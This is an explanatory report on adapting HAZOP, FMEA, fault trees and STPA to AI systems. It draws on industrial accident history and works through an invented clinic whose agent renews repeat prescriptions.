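# Applying HAZOP, STPA and other industrial hazard analysis methods to AI systems

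## What the methods are and how high-hazard industries developed them

Hazard analysis is a structured way of working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Chemical companies, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and armed forces have relied on it for decades, and researchers and some AI developers now apply the same methods to AI systems. The best known is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece might depart from what its designers intended. In a newer method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), the team examines who or what controls the system and how a command could be dangerous. The two methods rest on different ideas of why accidents happen.

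A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018), engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and leaked information. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One of their examples is a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material. The release is the hazard because the plant's engineers can control it, whereas whether anybody dies depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which are outside their control. A safeguard is anything that prevents a hazard or keeps it from leading to a loss, such as a relief valve, an alarm or a second signature on a form.

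People trained in HAZOP use "hazard" differently from people trained in STPA. In the process industries it usually means a source of potential harm, such as a tank of flammable liquid. In STPA, the hazard is the escape of the liquid; the full tank doesn't count as one, because the plant can't operate without it. Leveson and Thomas similarly explain that being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it makes a crash possible, because aircraft need to fly. They also warn that analysts who know the older methods tend to list deviations and broken parts where STPA calls for a state of the whole system. For example, "brake failure" is a possible cause of the hazard that a vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. From here on, this report uses "hazard" in the STPA sense unless otherwise noted.

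The last term is accident model, a general account of how accidents come about. Every investigator works with one, often without stating it. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) points out that the model affects which data people collect after an accident and which factors they call causes, so a narrow model can lead them to miss relevant data and causes. Hazard analysis has developed largely through engineers discovering what their accident models had left out.

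### FMEA and fault trees

The oldest methods still in wide use come from military engineering. One of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from the 1940s. The analyst lists a system's components and the ways each could fail, then traces the effect of each failure on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. A relief valve, for example, can stick shut, stick open or leak, each with different consequences. Many teams then score the failures for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and deal with the highest scores first. The result is a long table with a row for each failure. FMEA is good at making sure that nobody forgets a part, but weaker on accidents that need two or three things to go wrong together.

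A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a single unwanted event back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst identifies what could directly cause the event, then what could directly cause each of those causes, until the branches end in basic failures. The branches are joined by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur. For example, Leveson and Thomas describe a chain of events in which moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts at a certain operating pressure. A fault tree would put the weak metal and the pressure under an AND gate. If the events are independent and have known probabilities, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the unwanted event. Probabilities multiply under an AND gate and,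 for rare events, roughly add under an OR gate. With a 1 in 100 chance of weak metal in a given year and a 1 in 50 chance of the pressure, the chance of a burst is 1 in 5,000.

Both methods rest on the same accident model, in which a part fails and sets off a chain of events that ends in a loss. According to Leveson and Thomas, this model works only if the parts behave the same alone as they do in the assembled system, feedback loops don't link them indirectly, and studying their interactions two at a time is enough. The electromechanical machines of the mid-twentieth century came close enough to meeting these conditions, and the remedies were clear: stronger parts, backup parts, and barriers to stop one failure from causing the next.

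### HAZOP and the chemical industry

HAZOP began as a response to plants that did not work properly as chemical companies scaled up fast in the 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then the dominant British chemical company, took about three years to bring one plant to full capacity and abandoned another within six months of starting it up. ICI's staff already knew method study, a factory management technique for questioning every step of a job, and Lihou (1990) traces HAZOP to its questions of what, how, when, where and why. In 1964, by Crawley's account, ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division applied this kind of questioning to the design of a new phenol plant. C&I's *Safety first* (2016), an article in the magazine of the Society of Chemical Industry, describes three people meeting three days a week for four months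 to look for possible deviations in the process and what they might cause.

In the resulting method, a team divides the design into nodes and pairs a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "other than". For "no flow" in a particular pipe, the team asks whether it could happen, what would cause it, and what it would do. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full procedure on a boiler plant in 1968. Few people remember them, but Crawley regards them as its real instigators.

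By then, fatal fires in 1965, 1966 and 1967 had made safety more urgent for ICI. According to C&I, the company had until then left safety to elderly foremen, retired army officers and graduates in non-technical subjects, who concentrated on trips and falls. In 1968 it appointed Trevor Kletz, a chemist who had managed plants, as its first technical safety adviser. Kletz thought that nearly every accident had happened before, and after a new one he liked to tell colleagues, "don't write a report, I have it on file already". He did much to develop HAZOP and more than anyone to spread it, partly by writing the first book on it, published in 1983.

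ICI's H. G. Lawley published the first account of the method in 1974, according to *HAZOP*, a French engineering reference from Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Two of Lawley's colleagues, Knowlton and Shipley, wrote a guide in 1976, and the Chemical Industries Association published one for the whole British chemical industry in 1977.

An accident the same year brought HAZOP to wider attention. On 1 June 1974, an explosion and fire killed 28 people at a plant that made an ingredient of nylon near the English village of Flixborough. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, calls the result a step change in how the industry thought about process safety, but notes that ICI was already using HAZOP routinely on new plants. Soon afterwards, the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first HAZOP course outside ICI, and every place was taken. Kletz drew a further lesson, which he thought the official inquiry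 had missed. The explosion was so large because the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material, partly because only 6% of the raw material reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated. A process that converted more on each pass would have held less flammable material. Kletz put the principle into the title of a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". It is still a useful reminder to consider reducing the hazard itself when an analysis recommends only another alarm.

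Ten years later, in December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. The immediate trigger was a small omission during the washing of some pipes, when someone left out a metal disc that should have kept water from getting past. Leveson argues that calling this the root cause would be misleading, because managers under pressure to cut costs had already switched off refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. A similar leak had occurred the year before without the same consequences. She writes that with the plant in that condition, some other slip would have set off the disaster if this one had not.

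Both disasters slowly led to new legal duties. Flixborough and a 1976 dioxin release at Seveso, Italy, led the European Community to adopt a directive in 1982 that required operators of dangerous plants to identify their major-accident hazards. In the United States, Bhopal and several domestic explosions led to the federal process safety rule of 1992, which made process hazard analysis compulsory at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Process hazard analysis is the general name for structured reviews of this kind. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, 2022) lists HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and simpler "what-if" reviews among them. Many companies add layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which calculates how often harm would occur given the safeguards in place.

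HAZOP covers more than FMEA or a fault tree. For example, too much liquid can flow through a pipe while every valve is working, and a HAZOP team will ask about it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) credits the method with considering deviations as well as failures, and calls it very powerful. But a deviation is a departure from the design intent, so the team needs that intent to be safe. A HAZOP can still sometimes reveal that it isn't. Crawley describes a HAZOP of a written procedure for a batch process, carried out for a 2015 guide to the method, which led the team to conclude that the procedure itself was dangerous. HAZOP was developed on large plants that ran steadily for months, and people have had to adapt it each time they applied it to something else.

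### The Therac-25

Software was harder for all these methods to handle, and the case engineers still teach is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

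The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it treated the patient with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe strength. For deeper ones it produced X-rays by firing a beam with roughly a hundred times the current at a metal target, with a filter behind the target to even out the X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. Anyone who knew the design could see that the strong beam must never come on without the target and filter in place. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of this protection, some of it reused from the earlier machines.

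AECL's engineers carried out a hazard analysis in March 1983, using a fault tree. They left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and four in a billion to the computer selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. Judging by the stated assumptions, both figures covered only faults in the computer's hardware.

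In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, changed the letter to "e" and tapped quickly through the other fields. One part of the program had already read the first entry and begun setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed a correction made in that time. Another part read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons, and no check compared the two settings. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had many times before. Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, where the doctor had ordered 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened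 to another man at the centre, and he died within a month.

Leveson and Turner give several reasons not to blame the Tyler accidents on the software bug alone. The same error existed in the Therac-20. Physics staff at the University of Chicago had long noticed that fuses blew on that machine whenever a new class of students began practising, because the students edited the screen in odd ways. The Therac-20's hardware cut off the beam, and nobody was hurt. The operator in Tyler was used to a machine that stopped constantly for trivial reasons; a therapist elsewhere reported around 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The operator's typing speed also mattered, and AECL had made fast entry possible after operators complained about retyping data.

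Organisational failures also contributed to the deaths. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and announced that its modifications had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital staff thought an overdose unlikely, partly because of that claim. AECL's staff told the physicist in Tyler that they knew of no overexposures by the Therac-25, although they had investigated the Hamilton case months before. American rules at the time did not require hospitals to report such incidents.

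Three decades later, Leveson (2017) concluded in *The Therac-25* that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, since the same code that killed people on one machine tripped a fuse on the other. She reads the record as showing that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, with the program doing what its developers asked. Testing a program against its specification therefore shows less about its safety than it seems to. She also writes that in every software-related accident she has investigated or read about, somebody had produced a probability to show that it could not happen. This is one expert's experience rather than a survey, but the 1983 fault tree is an example.

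### STAMP

In the lecture slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, Leveson distinguishes accidents in which parts fail from accidents in which the parts may all do their jobs and the harm comes from how they interact. The Therac-25 is a mixed case, since the program did contain an error, and a defender of fault trees could reply that AECL drew a bad one. An accident at a chemical reactor in England, described in Leveson's 2004 paper, leaves less room for this reply. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone in, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The computer sounded the alarm and left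 the water flow low. The reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. The software had met its requirements, and more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

Her answer was a new accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she later set out in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, an accident is the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour, and broken parts are one of the things the system has to control. The basic unit is a safety constraint, a condition that the system must maintain to avoid a hazard. In the reactor, water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst enters. The software therefore had to open the water valve first every time, but nobody had written that rule down.

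STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system rather than its individual parts. An engineer can assess a valve's reliability by examining the valve alone, but its safety depends on what it is connected to, so the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another.

The model describes the whole system as a hierarchy of control. Each level sets limits on the one below and needs feedback on whether they hold. At the bottom, a program or an operator controls a physical process. The next levels up are managers, then the company, then regulators and insurers, and finally the legislature. A controller is any person, organisation or program that issues commands, which are called control actions. It needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a process model, which is its representation of that state.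 A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while a program's may be only a few stored variables. Many accidents happen when the process model doesn't match the actual state of the process, either because feedback was wrong, late or missing, or because the process model was wrong from the start.

As at the reactor, the people involved in the Therac-25 accidents acted sensibly on a wrong picture of what they were controlling, which explains the accidents better than a chain of failures does. The operator in Tyler believed that the patient had received too little radiation because the display showed an underdose, so it was reasonable for her to continue. AECL's staff believed that an overdose was impossible and interpreted each new report accordingly. Regulators could not correct them while hospitals had no duty to report.

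STAMP also accounts for changes in a system over time. People adapt their work to save time and money. Each adjustment looks harmless locally, but the margin of safety shrinks without anyone deciding to reduce it. Leveson's main example is Bhopal. An analysis that treats the design as fixed will miss this change, even if the analysis was good when the team approved it.

STAMP's wider view does not produce a probability like the fault tree's 1 in 5,000, because it treats risk as depending on how well the controls enforce the constraints. Leveson considers this an advantage where software is involved, since she thinks such figures are mostly invented, but managers who have to choose between two expensive safeguards may disagree. Much of the published case for STAMP also comes from her and her collaborators. Leveson's 2026 paper reports wide use of STPA in aviation, defence and car-making, but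 less in the process industries, where HAZOP is still the common choice. She acknowledges that scientific comparison of the two methods there is only beginning.

Two methods apply the model. In STPA, the forward-looking one, analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (a diagram of who or what controls what), look for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action might happen. A team can start STPA while a system is still a concept, before there is a detailed design to examine with a HAZOP or an FMEA.

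CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory) applies the same model to an accident that has already happened. Investigators ask why the controls, from the equipment up to the regulator, did not prevent it, and why the people involved thought they were doing the right thing.

| Method | Question | Starting point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each part fail, and what follows? | A list of components | A table of failures and their effects |
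| Fault tree | What combinations of failures could cause this event? | One unwanted event | A diagram of causes, often with a probability |
| HAZOP | How could this part of the system depart from its intent? | A detailed design, divided into nodes | A record of deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and actions |
| LOPA | How often would harm occur with these safeguards? | One sequence of events, often from a HAZOP | An estimated frequency of harm |
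| STPA | How could control of the system become unsafe? | Losses and hazards, then a control structure | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety constraints |
| CAST | Why did the controls not prevent this loss? | An accident or incident | An explanation covering every level of control, with recommendations |

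## Setting the scope, naming the losses and choosing a method

Before looking for hazards, a team has to decide what system to analyse, which losses to prevent, who should take part and which method to use. An invented example will illustrate these decisions here and later on. A clinic handles 1,000 repeat-prescription requests a day with an agent, a program in which a language model can operate tools as well as write text. For each request, the agent reads the patient's record, then either drafts a renewal for a pharmacist to approve or refers the request to a doctor.

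The clinic is invented, but in January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, but the company behind it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

### Drawing the boundary

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that reviews centred on the model overlook the safeguards around it, such as monitoring, human oversight and screen design. They treat a language model as an unreliable component and focus on what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong.

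In the constructed clinic, even if the model summarised every record perfectly, patients could come to harm from problems that no test of the model would reveal. A hospital may have changed a patient's dose last week without the letter reaching the record. The pharmacists may also have too little time to check the drafts. If the agent drafted 800 renewals a day and two pharmacists each spent eight hours approving them, they would have 72 seconds per draft.

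*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI, starting with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts crime. Developers can check the model's outputs for bias, but police officers still decide whom to arrest. If officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and developers retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns. The analysis therefore has to cover where the data come from and how officers use the predictions.

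Another of Dobbe's cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health, which would have shown them the need for a proper way to contest one.

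The boundary of the analysis should also include managers. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking at a phone. American investigators named the driver's behaviour as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. An analysis limited to the car and its driver would have missed all three problems.

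Leveson and Thomas's handbook recommends drawing the system boundary to include whatever the system's designers have some control over. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) followed this rule in *From Silos to Systems* when they adapted STPA to AI in three case studies. They drew their boundaries around the processes of development and use, because developers choose the data and the design but have little control over what a model learns from them.

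A boundary can also be too loose. When Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analyzed an image generator, they found the boundary "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to producing and publishing a particular kind of output. For a general-purpose model, then, the sensible unit to analyze is one deployment, such as a clinic using a language model to renew prescriptions. That is narrow enough for the clinic to list the hazards, which nobody could do for every possible use of the model.

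The constructed clinic draws its boundary as follows:

- **Inside:** the model and its instructions; the tools for reading records, drafting renewals and referring requests; the records themselves; the form that patients fill in and the messages they receive; the pharmacists and doctors; and the managers who set staffing, targets and the rules for updating the agent.
- **Outside:** the supplier's training of the model, the hospitals that send letters, the pharmacies that dispense the medicines, and the regulator.

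The clinic can't control how the supplier trains the model, but it can decide whether to adopt a new version, how to test it and when to switch it off. Those decisions are therefore inside the boundary.

### Naming the losses

There is often no agreement on what counts as a loss for an AI system, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft crash is a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon treat this as a main reason for adapting STPA. They sort losses into three kinds: traditional safety losses such as injury, performance losses such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses such as reduced privacy or diversity.

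People who assess these harms for a living disagree about how to define them. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. Some defined the risks of AI as harm to users or society, others as breaches of the company's own principles, and a few as violations of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm while engineers often think in terms of failure. Many still saw some value in loose definitions, because a strict one might exclude harms from new technology.

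In the handbook's simple procedure for listing losses, the team identifies the stakeholders, asks what each one values, and turns each value into a loss. Losses should not mention components or causes, so "pharmacist error" does not belong on the list. The team should also write down any loss it decides to exclude. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon admit that none of this forces analysts to be thorough, but it makes omissions visible so that others can challenge them.

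Much therefore depends on who is asked. Dobbe warns that safety methods can entrench existing power relationships, and wants vulnerable people to help design a system and its controls. Perrone reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Utah pilot. Utah's medical licensing board, by its head's account, found out about the pilot through news coverage. In March, 11 members of the licensing board asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. Consulting them earlier might not have produced agreement, but the state would have heard their objections before patients began using the system.

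The constructed clinic settles on four losses:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers harm, from a medicine or from going without one.
- **L-2:** A patient unfairly misses out on treatment, or waits longer than others with the same need.
- **L-3:** Confidential health information reaches people who have no right to it.
- **L-4:** The clinic has to suspend its repeat-prescription service.

L-2 is the contested loss. If the agent refers every request it finds unclear, and the doctors take longer to reply than the pharmacists, patients who write poor English will wait longer. A manager may see this as reasonable caution, while a patient may see it as discrimination. If the team can't agree, it can keep L-2 on the list and record the disagreement, since deleting it would settle the matter in the manager's favour.

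The team then works out which states of the system could lead to these losses. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" here, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. The clinic's four hazards, with the losses they can lead to, are:

- **H-1:** A patient has an approved prescription that does not suit their current condition or their other medicines. [L-1, L-4]
- **H-2:** A patient's medicine runs out before the clinic has decided on their request. [L-1, L-2, L-4]
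- **H-3:** Someone with no right to see a patient's record is able to read it. [L-3, L-4]
- **H-4:** Patients with the same clinical need get different decisions or waiting times for reasons unrelated to that need. [L-2, L-4]

H-1 is a hazard rather than a loss because the pharmacy that dispenses the medicine may still notice the mistake. The clinic can't count on that, since the pharmacy is outside its boundary.

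A list of four hazards fits the handbook's advice, which is to group hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. Without such a limit, lists can grow much longer. Hong and colleagues used a language model to analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails, and listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The lists took a few minutes to generate and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated one of the hazards, which was that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. But some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing safeguards rather than hazards in the STPA sense. A language model is useful for suggesting stakeholders and losses that a team has forgotten, as long as people cut the list down afterwards.

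Naming losses won't settle whether a system should exist. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues point out that FMEA or STPA might make a gender classifier slightly safer without addressing the objection to classifying people's gender by machine. Dobbe is more hopeful that these methods can help people decide when to use AI. An analysis can show that nobody is able to enforce a necessary constraint, which is a good reason not to deploy, but it doesn't settle whether the system's purpose is worthwhile.

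### The team and the information it needs

For the clinic, a reasonable team would be a pharmacist who approves drafts, a doctor who receives referrals, a receptionist who hears the complaints, the engineer who connected the agent to the records, a manager, and one or two patients who take long-term medicines. Someone trained in the chosen method should lead the sessions. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), an early survey of risk assessment techniques for AI companies, recommends workshops that bring together people from different functions, and warns that participants who don't know the technique or the subject may produce a false sense of security.

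Assembling and training such a team takes time and effort. In the 2022 interviews, a product manager said that the people whose expertise you need are usually not on your own team, so you have to find them and brief them. Thomas (2024), who teaches STPA at MIT, estimates that becoming proficient takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Another complaint from the interviews was that the people who assess a component may have no power to act on what they find. The clinic's manager should therefore take part in the analysis, or at least be required to respond to the team's recommendations.

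The team needs the agent's instructions, a list of its tools and permissions, its data sources, staffing levels and any records of past mistakes. It also needs to know how people actually work. Dobbe notes that operators often depart from written procedures for good reasons, such as lack of time or a better understanding of the job than the designer had. For example, if the pharmacists approve familiar drugs in batches, the team should analyse that practice even if the manual describes a different one.

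The clinic will know much less about the model, which it bought from a supplier. Dobbe, following Leveson, traces the most serious software problems to outsourced development, which separates the people who understand the work from the people who write the program, so requirements get lost. More access would help only up to a point. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that even developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because it was produced by training rather than designed by hand. Nor can the clinic work out from the supplier's benchmark results how often a patient will get the wrong dose. The same paper cautions that scores on capability tests are only an input to a risk assessment.

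A deployer in this position can still do a useful analysis. It can ask the supplier for known weaknesses, test results and advance notice of changes, and it can test the agent on the deployer's own past requests. It should write down its assumptions about anything it can't find out. The clinic, for example, might assume that the model detects conflicting entries in a record, and then ask what would catch the error if it didn't. Hazard analysis works reasonably well with a part the team can't see inside, if the team assumes that part will sometimes fail and looks for protection elsewhere in the system.

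### Choosing a method

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest deciding whether an AI system needs formal hazard analysis by considering its potential impact, the resources available and whether anyone might attack it. For an internal reporting tool that trained staff use and that can't alter data, they think ordinary good engineering, such as limiting access and making the software fail safely, is usually enough. They expect formal hazard identification to be worthwhile for more complex or valuable systems. The clinic's agent clearly warrants formal analysis because its mistakes could kill someone.

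| Situation | Method | Where it fits in the constructed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Work follows a defined flow, and each step has a clear intent | HAZOP | The path of a request from the patient's form to the approved prescription |
| The team can list separate components and how each might fail | FMEA | The record connection, the drafting tool and the referral queue |
| People and software direct, check or overrule one another | STPA | The relations between agent, pharmacists, doctors and managers |

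HAZOP suits the path of a request because staff already know what should happen at each step and can use the guidewords to imagine what else could happen. Its main drawback is still that it assumes the intended action is safe. If the clinic's rule is to renew any medicine a doctor prescribed within the past two years, an agent that follows the rule perfectly produces no deviation, even when a patient should have had a blood test first.

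Many of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 liked FMEA's ordered steps, and some already did something similar. But they noticed that it gives no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact. It is also hard to apply inside a large model, because the model's functions are spread across the whole network and don't divide into parts. Scoring is difficult too. One researcher said of some future harms that you don't know whether they are 10% or 90% likely. The interviewees had no background in safety engineering and were giving first impressions after about five minutes' introduction to each method.

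The same practitioners liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses and places a model within a larger decision-making process. Thomas (2020) lists human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the problems STPA can help anticipate. But the practitioners expected STPA to require more training and more coordination between teams than FMEA, and several wanted evidence that it worked before trying it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people work together, such as making decisions jointly.

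Koessler and Schuett were also cautious about STPA. They considered only catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping human control, and included STPA because it can deal with complex interactions. But they found it complicated, thought its advantage over older methods was still contested, and suggested that it may find different causes rather than more causes. They advised starting with a bow tie, a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes and preventive measures on the left, and its consequences and the measures to limit them on the right. A bow tie is quick to draw, but it shows only straight chains of events and often records what people already know. The team could then use STPA for the complex issues.

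Two of their reasons have weakened since 2023. They complained that STPA had no standard procedure, but the engineering body SAE now has a standard for it, J3307, which covers uses including defence contracts, healthcare and online maps. They also left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AI company then seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They recommended reconsidering this if employees began overseeing dangerous AI. A clinic's risks are smaller, but its pharmacists do this kind of routine checking, so methods for studying human error are worth using there.

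Koessler and Schuett also advise against relying on a single technique. Where the stakes justify the effort, a team can use several in sequence, in an order that depends on how much the team can still change. If the clinic has not yet decided how much authority to give the agent, it should start with STPA, since the results may shape that decision. If the agent is already running, a HAZOP of the request path is easier to start with, because staff can follow it without learning a new theory. The team can then use STPA to examine questions from the HAZOP about who checks whom, and FMEA to examine the few components on which everything depends. If someone might try to trick the agent into renewing an opioid, the clinic should also have testers attack it.

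## Running a HAZOP on an AI system

Suppose the constructed clinic's agent is already running, so the team starts with a HAZOP of the path that a request takes. The usual guide is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), known to engineers as IEC 61882. It comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets international standards for electrical and electronic equipment. HAZOP began with a phenol plant, but the standard's definitions suit software surprisingly well. A node can be a step in a procedure or a clause in a contract, and the material that passes through it can be data.

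### The procedure

The team first divides the system into nodes. Under the standard, the team must be able to define what each node is for, and nodes should be smaller where the system is complex or the possible consequences are serious.

Next, the team writes down each node's design intent, the behaviour the designer wants from it. IEC suggests describing an input and its source, an activity, and an output and its destination. For the clinic's record retrieval, the input is the patient's identity, taken from the request form. The activity is looking up the patient's medicines, doses, allergies, test results and hospital letters. The output is an up-to-date copy of all of these, for that patient only, sent to the drafting step.

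The team then pairs each parameter with each guideword and asks questions about the resulting deviation. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) list the questions for "more flow". Could there be more flow? Would it be dangerous or make operation less efficient? Would the operator know about it? What change would prevent it, make it less likely or protect against the consequences? Is that change worth its cost, and who will make it? A recorder enters the answers in a worksheet, with a row for each deviation.

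The table below sets a row for a cooling-water pipe beside a row for the clinic's record retrieval. Both are constructed examples.

| | Chemical plant | Clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water pipe to a reactor | Record retrieval |
| Design intent | Carry enough water to keep the reactor below its maximum temperature | Supply the drafting step with the patient's complete, current record |
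| Parameter and guideword | Flow, "no" | Content, "no" |
| Deviation | No water reaches the reactor | No hospital letters reach the agent |
| Cause | The pump stops, or someone leaves a valve shut | The connection to the letters times out and returns an empty list |
| Consequence | The reactor overheats and may burst | The agent drafts a renewal at a dose that the hospital has since changed |
| Safeguard | High-temperature alarm, relief valve | The pharmacist can open the letters but has little time to |
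| Action | Fit a low-flow alarm | Make the connection report an error, and refer the request to a doctor |

The rows look alike, but it is harder to tell whether the operator would know about the agent's failure. A flow meter would show that the water had stopped, but an empty list of letters looks the same whether the connection failed or the patient has never been to hospital, and the agent's draft would read just as well in either case. A team working on a language model should ask in every row whether the operator would know.

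The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends a team of about five to eight people. The leader should be independent of the organisation that runs the plant, and at least one member should have the authority to approve expensive changes. The meeting is for finding problems, so the team should leave difficult solutions for later. The department also warns that its outline is not enough for a group that has never done a HAZOP, so the clinic would probably need to bring in an experienced leader for the first few sessions.

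### A worksheet for the clinic

The constructed clinic divides the path of a request into four nodes, with these design intents:

- **Request intake:** pass on every medicine that the patient asks for, under the right patient's name, on the day the form arrives.
- **Record retrieval:** supply that patient's complete, current record and nobody else's.
- **Drafting:** draft a renewal at the current dose, or refer the request to a doctor if the record is unclear.
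- **Pharmacist's queue:** show a pharmacist each draft, with enough information and time to check it, before the patient's medicine runs out.

The team picks three parameters (content, quantity and timing) and the standard's seven basic guidewords. "No" means none of the intent happens. "More" and "less" mean too much or too little. "As well as" means the intent happens along with something extra, and "part of" means only some of it happens. "Reverse" means the opposite of the intent happens, and "other than" means something else entirely happens. The standard also has "early", "late", "before" and "after", but the clinic uses "less timing" for too early and "more timing" for too late.

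Four nodes, three parameters and seven guidewords give 84 candidate deviations. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take seven hours, or about two half-day sessions. Six of them appear below with the clinic's hazard numbers. H-1 is an approved prescription that doesn't suit the patient, and H-3 is someone reading a record they have no right to see.

| Node | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action (owner) |
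|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request intake | **More quantity:** a patient asks for a reliever inhaler every three weeks instead of every three months | The patient's asthma is getting worse | The agent drafts each renewal as usual, and nobody reviews the patient (H-1) | None, since each request satisfies the renewal rule | Set a frequency above which the agent refers the request (doctor) |
| Record retrieval | **Less timing:** the agent reads the record too early | A hospital letter arrives between drafting and approval | The pharmacist approves the old dose (H-1) | None | Check the record again at approval and withdraw the draft if it has changed (engineer) |
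| Record retrieval | **As well as content:** the record includes another patient's letter | A receptionist filed it under a similar name | The agent uses the wrong dose, or mentions the letter in a message to the patient (H-1, H-3) | Pharmacist's check | Match the name and date of birth on every letter (engineer) |
| Drafting | **Other than content:** the draft gives a dose the patient no longer takes | The record lists an old and a new dose, and the agent picks the old one | The patient gets the wrong dose (H-1) | Pharmacist's check | Refer conflicting doses to a doctor, and test the agent on past records that contain them (engineer) |
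| Drafting | **Reverse quantity** | No sensible meaning | – | – | – |
| Pharmacist's queue | **More quantity:** twice the usual number of drafts arrive in a day | Requests build up over a public holiday | Pharmacists approve familiar drugs in batches and miss an error (H-1) | None | Add a pharmacist on those days (manager) |

An engineer who saw "more quantity" at request intake would probably think of patients pressing the button twice, and might add a filter to delete repeats. A doctor or pharmacist would recognise that a patient who keeps running out of a reliever inhaler may have badly controlled asthma, a warning sign that the filter would hide. The team needs a clinician to fill in this row, because the agent has made no mistake and no log would contain an error.

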